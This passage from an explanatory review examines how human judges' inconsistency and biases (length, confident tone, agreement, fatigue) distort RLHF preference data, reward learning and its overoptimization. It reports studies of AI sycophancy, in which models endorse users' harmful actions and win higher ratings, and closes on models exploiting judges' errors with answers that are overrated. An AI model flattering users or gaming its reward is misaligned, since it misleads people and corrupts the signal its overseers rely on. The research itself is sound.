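| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

In one extreme case, a judge gave the reactor request 100 in one wording and 0 in the other, but the averages are more informative. For the app, more than a fifth of the judges changed their rating by over 30 points, but in both directions, and the average barely changed, as with random error. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, so many judges must have reacted to the wording in the same way, which is a systematic error.

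In the other four pairs, one request was worse by the researchers' criteria. In about 8% of the ratings, the judge scored the milder request as worse by more than 15 points. For example, one judge gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version.

A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent and which were worse, and the number of pairs was small. Ghafouri and colleagues list both as limitations. It is also unclear how much of the change in ratings the wording caused. To find out, researchers would have to show some judges the same request twice and see how much their ratings change when the wording stays the same.

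### Removing inconsistent judges

Ghafouri and colleagues then used a different measure to examine whether inconsistency affects the labels a developer would train on. They sorted the requests in PluriHarms into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each judge's ratings within a theme by the variation in random groups of the same judge's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means the judge rates requests within a theme more uniformly than chance would produce, and a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference. Most judges had an average ratio below 1.

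The more consistent half of the judges, those with the lower ratios, rated requests as more harmful by 13 points on average. Across all judges, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent judges tend to be more lenient, so their inconsistency is not ordinary noise. They also simulated a small annotation project by drawing five judges at a time and labelling each request as harmful or not by majority vote. Removing the most inconsistent judges flipped the majority label for 18.6% of the requests.

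In the appendix, the label flipped for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when only the more consistent half of the judges did the judging, and for 11 (7.3%) when only the less consistent half did. Together these make 18.7%, so the headline figure is probably their sum, and 11.3% is the better estimate of what removing the inconsistent judges does. The 13-point difference is between the two halves, so if they are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

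Even 11.3% would be a large effect if inconsistency were the cause, but that is doubtful for two reasons. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, on which the majority can flip when the pool of judges changes, so a randomly selected half of the judges would flip some labels too. The measure may also count careful judges as inconsistent. PluriHarms contains mild and severe requests, so a judge who distinguishes between them within a theme gets a higher ratio than one who condemns the whole theme. Some of the "inconsistent" judges may be lenient because they noticed that certain requests were fairly harmless.

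Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting these judges would produce a better reward model. Their data suggest that a developer could not easily identify inconsistent judges in advance. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, and the judges did not split into reliable and unreliable groups. The researchers also reject inattention as a full explanation, because inconsistencies persisted among judges who passed attention checks.

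### The signal in an unstable choice

Defenders of the standard approach can answer much of this by pointing out that random utility models, such as Bradley-Terry, are meant for people whose choices vary. On this view, a judge who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a reward model can learn as a reward gap of 1.1 (with β = 1). Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences when the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently. They object that the same model also fits people who have no preference or who respond to features that should not matter, such as an answer's position on the screen.

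*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small direct test of how unstable people's choices between AI outputs are. Participants chose between two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The model had used personal information about them for only one of the replies. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Same reply preferred again | Share |
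|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The sample is very small. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall share would run from about 57% to 77%, but only ten people made them, so the real interval should be wider. The difference between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other reply.

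Still, lack of expertise can't explain the changes, because the participants were saying which reply to their own question they preferred, and nobody was better placed to know that.

A rough calculation shows how much signal is left. Suppose a judge picks their usual favourite with probability *p* each time, independently, and never reports a tie. The probability of the same choice on both occasions is then

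*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

This equals 68% when *p* is 80%. A judge who changes their mind on about a third of the pairs may therefore still pick their usual favourite four times out of five. Such answers are worth training on if there are enough of them. The researchers were more cautious and used only the stronger preferences to train and test their reward model.

Judges seem to be steadier when the question is narrower and the delay shorter. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate the similarity of the two AI answers in each pair from 1 to 5. Each person saw three of the pairs again later in the task, with the answers swapped. Of the 24 repeated ratings of overall similarity, 16 did not change and the rest changed by at most one point. But similarity is probably easier to see than quality, and the judges may have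 remembered some pairs.

Pooled judgements can be very stable even when individual ones aren't. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared AI responses that placed advertisements differently. When the researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated preferences separately in each, reliability was 0.966 without a label on the advertisement and 0.975 with one. This supports the random utility reply, but only for random error. A bias that every judge shares will appear in both halves and make them agree.

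People without a preference can bias the training data because they don't necessarily choose at random. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When asked for a reason, none of them mentioned position, and they described differences in quality that did not exist. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to score the stockings on the right higher.

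### Reasons that judges give afterwards

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how far judges' explanations of their choices can be trusted. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of AI responses, picked the better one in each pair and then wrote a justification on the next page. Four times per person, that page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that presented it as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

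Many then defended the response they had rejected. One participant had chosen a cautious explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star, which connected the name with the planet Venus. The response swapped in for it stated flatly that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this response as specific and accurate.

Psychologists call this choice blindness, and had previously found it with photographs of faces and moral opinions. The participants had already made their choices before the swap, and an ordinary annotation project does not swap anything, so Wu goes too far in regarding it as a threat to the preference data themselves. Participants saw no labels and could not look at the two responses side by side, so some may have forgotten which was which. Some justifications also matched the original choice, which suggests that participants partly remembered it. The experiment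 does show that a fluent justification is poor evidence of a settled preference.

### Length and formatting

If a judge has no firm preference, or no time to form one, any visible feature of an answer can influence the choice. Researchers have measured the effects of length, tone and agreement on people judging AI outputs, but the evidence for order, wording and fatigue comes mostly from general psychology.

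Length is an obvious cue because a judge can see it before reading the answer. A longer answer looks more thorough, and headings and lists make it look organised. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In 2024 its team added terms for length and formatting to their Bradley-Terry model. Length predicted the votes far better than headings, lists or bold type did, and some models changed rank once the team adjusted for style.

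These votes can't show how much of the preference for longer answers is a mistake, because some of the longer answers may really have been better. To find out, researchers would have to cut the padding from those answers and collect new votes.

Judges don't always prefer the longer answer. Qiu and colleagues reproduce two explanations of what a "linear graph" is in mathematics, which 25 people had rated for quality on a scale from 1 to 5. The long one, which has many headings and gives a correct definition, averaged 3.20. The short one averaged 3.92, although it says that every point in such a graph has two connections and the points at either end of its own example have only one. The judges may have missed the contradiction, or preferred a brief answer despite it. One pair is weak evidence, but a developer who corrected these ratings for length would make the result worse by further favouring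 the shorter, wrong answer.

The same researchers found a hint that formatting influences overall impressions. They took three pairs of answers with different content and gave both answers in each pair headings, bullet points, emphasis, and formulaic openings and closings. Judges rated these pairs as less similar in meaning than ordinary pairs of loosely related answers (between 1.75 and 2.50, against an average of 2.62), but as equally or slightly more similar overall. There were only three pairs, and the judges rated similarity rather than quality, so the effect still needs to be tested properly.

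Researchers also can't measure the judges' preference for length by looking at a reward model, because the model can favour length for reasons that have nothing to do with the judges. When Wu swapped half the labels at random, so that the labels contained no information about quality, the trained reward model still tended to give longer responses higher scores. The correlation between score and length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the original labels.

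### Confident tone

People who are sure of something often sound sure, so a listener who can't check a claim may reasonably use tone as a guide. Tone is a less reliable guide with AI outputs, because a model's false claims can sound as confident as its true ones.

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo instructed language models to write more or less assertively and had people mark the errors in the results. The judges tended to overlook factual errors in assertive writing. The study also found that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy, so even the errors that judges noticed affected the scores less than they should have.

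The models date from 2023, and the size of the effect may differ for today's models, whose errors are fewer and probably harder to spot. But the mechanism requires only a judge who cannot easily check the claim, which happens more often as the subject gets harder.

### Agreement with the judge

People also tend to like answers that agree with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters users or tells them what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues linked sycophancy to human judgement in 2023. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, they found sycophancy in several widely used assistants, then analysed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views.

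The effect should be strongest when the judge is also the user. A judge who evaluates someone else's conversation may count flattery of the user as a fault, unless the judge shares the user's view.

The most detailed evidence concerns advice about personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or other harms. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

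An earlier version of the work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes two of these experiments and what participants thought of the replies. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict and imagined themselves as the person an online community had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers made the model sycophantic for some participants and not for others.

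The sycophantic replies made participants more convinced that they were right, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 1 point in the second. Participants also rated these replies about 9% higher in quality in both experiments, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The advice thus seems to have misled people and earned their approval at the same time. If a developer used such ratings as a reward, training would favour the sycophantic replies. (OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o in 2025 because it had become too sycophantic.)

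People don't always prefer agreement. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions in 30 settings from economics and the social sciences. The AI model flattered its users and mentioned more reasons for their first inclination. Its advice still moved them away from that inclination on average, because it was also informative. Participants did not prefer a more sycophantic version.

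The two sets of results are compatible if people value agreement more when their own conduct is in question. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend wants to hear that they behaved well, while someone making an economic decision may have little reason to defend a first guess. Neither experiment tests this explanation. Each person in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also saw only one kind of reply. They might have judged a sycophantic reply more harshly if they had seen it beside a franker one, as in the comparisons used for RLHF.

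### Order and wording

The stocking experiment suggests that judges may favour an answer because of its position. Developers can easily protect against this by randomising the order, as the researchers did for *LLMAdBench*. Suppose A is better than B by 1, and judges add 0.5 to whichever answer is on the right. With β = 1, an unbiased judge would choose A 73% of the time. If A is always on the left, the share falls to 62%. If A is on the left half the time, the two effects nearly cancel and the share is 72%. Randomising the order turns a systematic error into a mostly random one. Developers can't do the same with length or tone, which are part of the answer.

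Other effects from general psychology are harder to cancel. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues mention three that could affect judges. An irrelevant extra option can change which of two others people prefer, which could matter when judges rank four or more answers at once. A number seen beforehand can pull people's estimates towards it (anchoring), which could matter when a judge scores a mediocre answer straight after an excellent one. People may also stop looking once they find something good enough. But researchers have rarely applied this literature to the evaluation of open-ended text, as Voudouris and colleagues point out, so the size of these effects in RLHF data is mostly a guess.

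Small changes in a question's wording don't always matter. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), a study of how people reason about uncertain conclusions, 30 new participants rated 30 items again with slightly different instructions. Their average ratings put the items in almost the same order as before, with a correlation of 0.97. Another group, who had the original instructions, reached 0.98. However, the participants weren't judging AI outputs, and averages over 30 people can hide large changes in individual answers.

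### Fatigue and working conditions

Laboratory participants work for about half an hour, but professional judges may spend whole days on annotation. They can become tired, bored or upset, and any of these might change what they prefer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes a way to investigate this, but contains no data from judges. Its evidence is indirect and comes from psychological research showing that people use their mood as information about whatever they are judging, and from reports about content moderators, many of whom have handled large volumes of violent material for low pay and with little mental health support.

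Strain from moderating disturbing content could affect preference data when the same people compare AI responses on other days. The comparisons themselves may also cause strain if they involve self-harm, abuse or violence. The paper predicts that judges under sustained strain will increasingly prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation, mainly on prompts about distress, loneliness or loss.

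Judges under strain can bias the labels towards validating replies. If a share *f* of the judgements comes from people under strain, and strain raises the probability that they choose the validating reply by δ, the overall probability rises by *f* × δ. With *f* = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, a validating reply that would have won half of its comparisons now wins 53%. The reward model would then score it 0.12 higher than the alternative. This advantage is small for one pair, but validating replies would gain it across a whole class of prompts.

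Shared working conditions would also make a dataset look more informative than it is. Suppose 1,000 judges work in groups of 200, and the judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1. By a standard formula from survey statistics, they provide only as much information as 48 independent judges. Nobody has measured this correlation for RLHF, and the numbers in this example are illustrative.

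Exposure to distressing material may change a judge's preferences. This idea would gain support if preferences drifted after such exposure, and lose support if they stayed the same throughout a session and over months, once researchers had allowed for changes in the prompts, models and instructions. Either test requires records of what each judge saw, in what order and for how long. Annotation companies may have these records, but public datasets rarely include them.

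## Disagreement between judges and ways of pooling them

A developer who doubts one judge's answers can put the same questions to a second judge. If the judges pick the same answer in 71 of 100 pairs, their percentage agreement is 71%. The figure means little by itself, because two people who click at random would agree about half the time.

### Agreement, chance and accuracy

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic, now called Cohen's kappa, that allows for chance:

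κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Researchers calculate chance agreement by assuming that each judge answers at random, with the same overall shares of yes and no as in their real answers. Suppose two judges decide whether pieces of medical advice are safe, and agree on 71% of them. If both say yes half the time, they would agree on 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.42. If both say yes 80% of the time, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% by chance, so kappa is only (0.71 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.09.

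Neither statistic measures accuracy, but a developer can infer accuracy from agreement under strong assumptions. Say each judge is right with probability *a*, errs equally often in both directions, and errs independently of the other judge. The two then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

An agreement of 71% implies that *a* is about 82%. (Judges who are right only 18% of the time would agree just as often, so the developer must also assume that they beat chance.)

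Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy when judges make the same errors. Suppose that in a fifth of the pairs the wrong answer is so fluent that each judge picks it 82% of the time, while on all other pairs each judge picks the right answer 82% of the time. Agreement is 71% on both kinds of pair, so the developer doesn't notice the problem, but the judges are right only 69% of the time overall.

### How often experts agree

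*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gave judges far better conditions than most annotation projects do. It presents OpenAI's benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, including law and nursing, with tasks that take a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled work by AI models and human professionals, spending over an hour on each comparison. Two experts who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time.

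That figure differs from plain percentage agreement because two judges get half credit when one declares a tie and the other picks a side. A verdict counts as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two verdicts.

Patwardhan and colleagues did not calculate kappa, which they considered less suited to ordered scores like these, although weighted kappa exists for such scores. Some correction for chance would have helped, because they found that judges agreed most about the weakest models, whose work nearly always loses. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, and two judges who awarded wins at random at that rate, without ties, would agree 78% of the time.

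The experts may also have recognised some of the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. If the experts shared an opinion of a model, recognising it would have raised their agreement without making them more accurate.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, report a figure that looks much worse. They compared four AI systems that write research proposals. Two researchers in natural language processing ranked the four proposals on each of ten topics they knew well, without knowing which system had written which. They ranked them separately for novelty, significance, feasibility, clarity and expected effectiveness, and could declare ties. The rankings yielded 150 comparisons between the new system and its three rivals:

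| The two judges' verdicts | Share of comparisons | Credit on GDPval's measure |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 44% | 1 |
| A tie and a preference | 46% | ½ |
| Opposite preferences | 10% | 0 |

These judges would score 67% on GDPval's measure, close to the occupational experts' 71%. Most of the gap between 44% and 71% therefore comes from how the two studies count ties.

The judges rarely contradicted each other, partly because one of them often declared a tie, which doesn't contradict either side. That judge declared ties in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, and the other in at most 17%. When both picked a side, they picked opposite sides at least 19% of the time. On clarity, they never picked opposite sides, but they gave the same verdict only 20% of the time. All these figures are rough because there were only two judges and ten topics. The 95% confidence interval for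 the 44% runs from 30% to 58%.

### Four causes of disagreement

The right response to a disagreement depends on why it happened. For medical advice, the main possibilities are:

| Cause | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | A judge misreads a dose | More judges |
| Differing expertise | Only one judge knows that two drugs interact | Better judges, or a chance to share what they know |
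| Vague criteria | One judge takes "helpful" to mean thorough, another to mean brief | Clearer instructions |
| Differing values | One judge puts a longer life above comfort, another does the reverse | A decision about whose values count, and how much |

Developers can partly tell these causes of disagreement apart. A slip should disappear when the same judge looks again, and rewriting the instructions should reduce disagreement about criteria. If two judges discuss their verdicts, the one who missed the drug interaction will probably change their verdict, but the one who values comfort has no reason to.

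The two researchers probably used ties differently because the criteria were vague. They seem to have disagreed about how small a difference should count as a tie. GDPval's disagreements are harder to classify. Experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, but judges also considered style, structure and appearance, and two good professionals may weigh those differently against accuracy.

Some disagreement between judges comes from stable differences in how they label, not just from slips. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who had each decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and had explained their decisions. Kappa between any two of them was between 0.31 and 0.41. One chose "neutral" more often than the others, and another chose "contradiction" more often. Given a single label and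 explanation, a classifier could tell which of the four had written it 57% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 annotations by the same person, it was right 96% of the time. Part of the classifier's accuracy comes from differences in writing style, and the items were sentence pairs rather than AI outputs.

### Majority votes

For slips, the classic argument for pooling is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If judges err independently and each is right more often than not, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. With five judges who are each right with probability *a*, the majority is right if three, four or all five are:

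P(majority right) = 10*a*³(1 − *a*)² + 5*a*⁴(1 − *a*) + *a*⁵

| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 45% | 41% | 31% |

Below 50%, the theorem works in reverse, and every added pair of judges makes the majority worse.

Few judges are wrong more than half the time across a whole dataset, but they can be on part of it. Suppose each judge is right on 80% of ordinary pairs, but on only 40% of the misleading pairs that make up a quarter of the data. Average accuracy is again 70%, but a majority of five is right 79% of the time instead of 84%. As more judges are added, accuracy approaches 75%, because the majority becomes almost certain to be right on each ordinary pair and wrong on each misleading one.

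### The cost of correlated errors

Averaged scores have the same problem, and here a short derivation shows how much it costs. Let *n* judges score an output, let each judge's error have variance σ², and let the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

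Var(average) = (σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For independent judges ρ is 0, and the variance is σ²/*n*. Correlated judges are therefore worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten judges are worth 10 / 3.7, or about 2.7. A hundred are worth 3.26, and no number of them can be worth more than 1 / 0.3, or 3.33.

In the equation *j* = *q* + *b* + *e*, the judges' errors are correlated when the bias *b* varies from one output to the next, as an undeserved bonus for length does. The correlation is the share of the judges' error variance due to *b*. Lowering this share helps a developer more than hiring more judges. If the correlation falls from 0.3 to 0.1, ten judges are worth 5.3 independent ones, well above what a hundred judges were worth before. Using judges with different training might lower the correlation, provided they also make different mistakes.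 Judges also agree when they are right, so the developer needs at least some outputs of known quality to measure how correlated their errors are.

### Reliability, confidence and discussion

If a developer knew each judge's accuracy *a*, they could weight each vote in proportion to log(*a* / (1 − *a*)), which is the best weighting when judges make independent errors on a two-way question. A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The better judge should therefore outvote five of the weaker ones.

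In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene described a way to estimate the judges' accuracy without knowing the right answers:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first guess at the right answer.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates by comparing that judge's answers with the guesses.
3. Recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to judges with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

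Their example was a set of anaesthetists' assessments of patients. The method can identify a judge who is too strict or too lenient as well as one who is careless. It assumes that, for a given right answer, the judges err independently. If most of them share a misconception, it will give the least weight to those who don't. Shejole and colleagues' separate β for each judge is a similar method for pairwise choices, though they tested it on photographed faces rather than AI outputs.

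Judges can also report how sure they are. In 2010, Bahrami and colleagues studied pairs of people who had to spot a faint visual target. When the two had similar eyesight and could talk freely, they did better together than the better of the two did alone. When their eyesight differed greatly, they did worse than the better one. The researchers explained both results with a model in which people accurately share how confident they are but not how reliable they are, so a poor observer who feels sure gets too much influence.

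In an experiment published in 2018, Navajas and colleagues asked a live audience of more than 5,000 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered first alone and then in groups of five that had to agree on an answer. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers.

Neither experiment involved AI outputs. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats it as an open question whether confidence weighting, pooling or discussion before rating would improve AI training. A developer could give less weight to choices that a judge felt unsure about, or to judges whose confidence is generally a poor guide to their accuracy.

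Results may be weaker on AI outputs. Someone who looks for a faint target usually knows when they barely saw it, but the judges fooled by a persuasive wrong answer may be the most confident. Discussion can spread expertise among judges and settle what the criteria mean, but it makes their judgements less independent. Five judges who have talked to each other should therefore count as one group. Navajas and colleagues got their result by averaging several groups that had talked separately.

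### Reward learning as an election

Weighting judges better helps only if there is a right answer to find. When judges want different things, a single reward model trained on their choices combines them as votes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard reward learning follows a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks options by how often people prefer them to the alternatives.

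The result follows from the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss is lowest when, for every answer, the number of wins that the scores predict equals the number of wins in the data:

sum over *b* of P(*a* over *b*) = sum over *b* of (share of judges who prefer *a* to *b*)

The left side grows with the score of *a*, and every answer is compared with the same set of answers, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair comes up equally often. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the proof also requires a reward model that can give any answer any score.

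*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green.

| Colour | Votes against red | Votes against green | Votes against blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Red wins, although three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Which output gets the highest reward can therefore depend on which other outputs were in the comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that adding similar options can change the winner.

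Siththaranjan and colleagues emphasise that the Borda count also gives judges a reason to lie. If the three judges who favour blue falsely say they prefer green to red, red drops to 4 votes, green rises to 5, and blue wins with 6.

The Borda count does have advantages. If everyone prefers one answer to another, it ranks that answer higher, and it favours options that most people can accept. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single judge labels each comparison, but the recorded majority for a pair may then be only one person's opinion.

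### What votes leave out

Votes record which answer people prefer but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students with low incomes, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose mentioning the grant costs 80% of users 1 point of benefit and gives the other 20% 10 points. Mentioning it then raises the average benefit by 1.2 points, even though 80% of users would vote against it.

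Reward learning ranks answers by their average benefit if differences between judges behave like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. In general it does not produce that ranking, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover it from comparisons alone. They add that giving little weight to extreme preferences is sometimes an advantage, since catering to whoever feels most strongly can be dangerous.

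Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average benefit can be lost in the worst case. They let each person's choices follow a separate Bradley-Terry model, with benefits between 0 and 1, and define distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit that training achieves. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

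(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

At β = 1 this is 1.08, so a method might secure 92% of the achievable benefit. At β = 5 it is 2.53, and the guarantee falls to 39%. The more consistent judges, at β = 5, leave the developer worse off because they pick the better answer almost every time, whether the difference is large or small. Less consistent judges pick it more often when the difference is large, so their vote shares carry information about how much better it is.

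For large β, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as this bound. It can be far worse when training must also keep the model close to its original behaviour, as developers normally require. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback searches for a mix of outputs that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote, and its worst case stays near the bound. These worst-case results do not show how much benefit is lost on a typical dataset.

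Developers can recover some of the missing information by recording who made each judgement. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes a training method that uses pairs of labels from the same person to better approximate the average reward across different types of user.

Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to give each answer a range of scores, which is wide where judges seem to disagree. They tested it on Anthropic data in which some judges had chosen the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored a harmful reply above a safe one for 25% of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into misbehaving. With the bottom of each range used as the score, their best version did so for 13%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell only from 68% to 66%.

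### Preferences as a target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that developers should add up preferences at all. They argue that people form preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences shift with the situation, with reflection and with social pressure. Sometimes a person cannot rank two options because the values involved can't be measured on a common scale. A reward model ranks them anyway, because it gives each answer a single number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade time against comfort. But they argue that a general-purpose assistant has no stable set of preferences to match.

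Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that developers misdescribe what RLHF does. In their view, a judge who compares two replies for harmlessness is reporting which one better meets a standard, not which one the judge would like to receive. The judge's choices should therefore be treated as evidence about the standard rather than as the goal of training. The goal should instead be a set of standards for the AI system's role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate.

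This changes how a developer should pool judgements. A majority vote can show that users would enjoy copyrighted stories from a chatbot, but it does not settle whether the chatbot should write them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might get a veto. If most judges fail to notice some form of discrimination, their labels will teach a model to produce it, so a developer might give more weight to the people whom the discrimination targets. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) similarly criticises RLHF for treating deep moral commitments and passing tastes alike.

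A defender of preferences can reply that standards don't remove the disagreement, because people also differ about what a good assistant would do, and somebody has to combine their views. A veto for copyright holders is itself a voting rule, and the people it overrules can ask for a justification. Negotiation can also depend on preferences. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreements that affected people would reach, and it assumes that these agreements maximise mutual benefit, measured by people's preferences or welfare. It acknowledges other possible measures, including shared standards of value.

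Pooling seems unavoidable, as the reply says, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that the developer must first know what the judges are being asked. If the question is whether advice meets a medical standard, a judge who keeps disagreeing with the others may well be unreliable. If the question is what people want, giving that judge less weight can silence a minority. In the college chatbot example, Dawid and Skene's method would probably rate the students from poorer families as bad judges and give the least weight to the people who need the grant.

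## What training does to the judges' errors

When developers evaluate a model, they average the scores of many outputs, so judges' errors in opposite directions cancel. When they train a model on the same kind of score, they make the highest-scoring outputs more likely, including any that scored highly because a judge overrated them.

### The best of 100 outputs

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to the same question. Their quality follows a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each answer's score is its quality plus an error, which is independent of the quality and has the same standard deviation.

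The developer keeps only the answer with the highest score. The highest of 100 draws from a normal curve is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, so the winner scores about 2.5 × 1.41 = 3.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of this is quality. When both averages are zero, it is

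expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and the judge's errors have equal spreads, quality makes up only half of the winning answer's score, with about 1.8 coming from quality and another 1.8 from the judge overrating it. Quality would make up 80% of the score if the errors had half the spread of quality, and only 20% if they had twice the spread. The share probably falls as a model improves, because its answers then differ less in quality while the judge's errors may be as large as before.

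Some errors do no harm in training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge who adds 1 point to every answer spoils an evaluation but leaves the ranking of the answers the same. The ranking does change if the judge adds the point only to long answers. Random errors matter less, but with limited data some do not cancel out, and the reward model repeats them whenever it scores a similar output.

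### When large errors are common

With normal errors, a wider search always finds better answers, even if they are only half as good as their scores suggest. This changes if large errors are more common than a normal curve allows. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 happens to contain something that completely fools the judge and adds 10 points to its score. The winner then has these values on average:

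| Answers to choose from | Score, normal errors | Quality, normal errors | Score, with rare large errors | Quality, with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.0 |

If one answer in 1,000 fools the judge, a sample of 100 usually contains no such answer, but a sample of 1,000 contains at least one 63% of the time. That answer wins whatever its quality, so as the sample grows, the score keeps rising while the quality falls.

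*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out what happens to the quality of answers as the developer demands ever higher scores. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If the judges' errors are independent of quality and light-tailed, as with a normal curve, quality keeps rising. Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme ones become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If the errors are independent of quality but heavy-tailed, and extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, answers above a very high score are on average no better than answers picked at random.

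Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour, but that does not reliably stop it from learning to give answers that judges overrate. A model could occasionally give an enormously overrated answer, which would raise its average reward a great deal while barely changing its overall behaviour.

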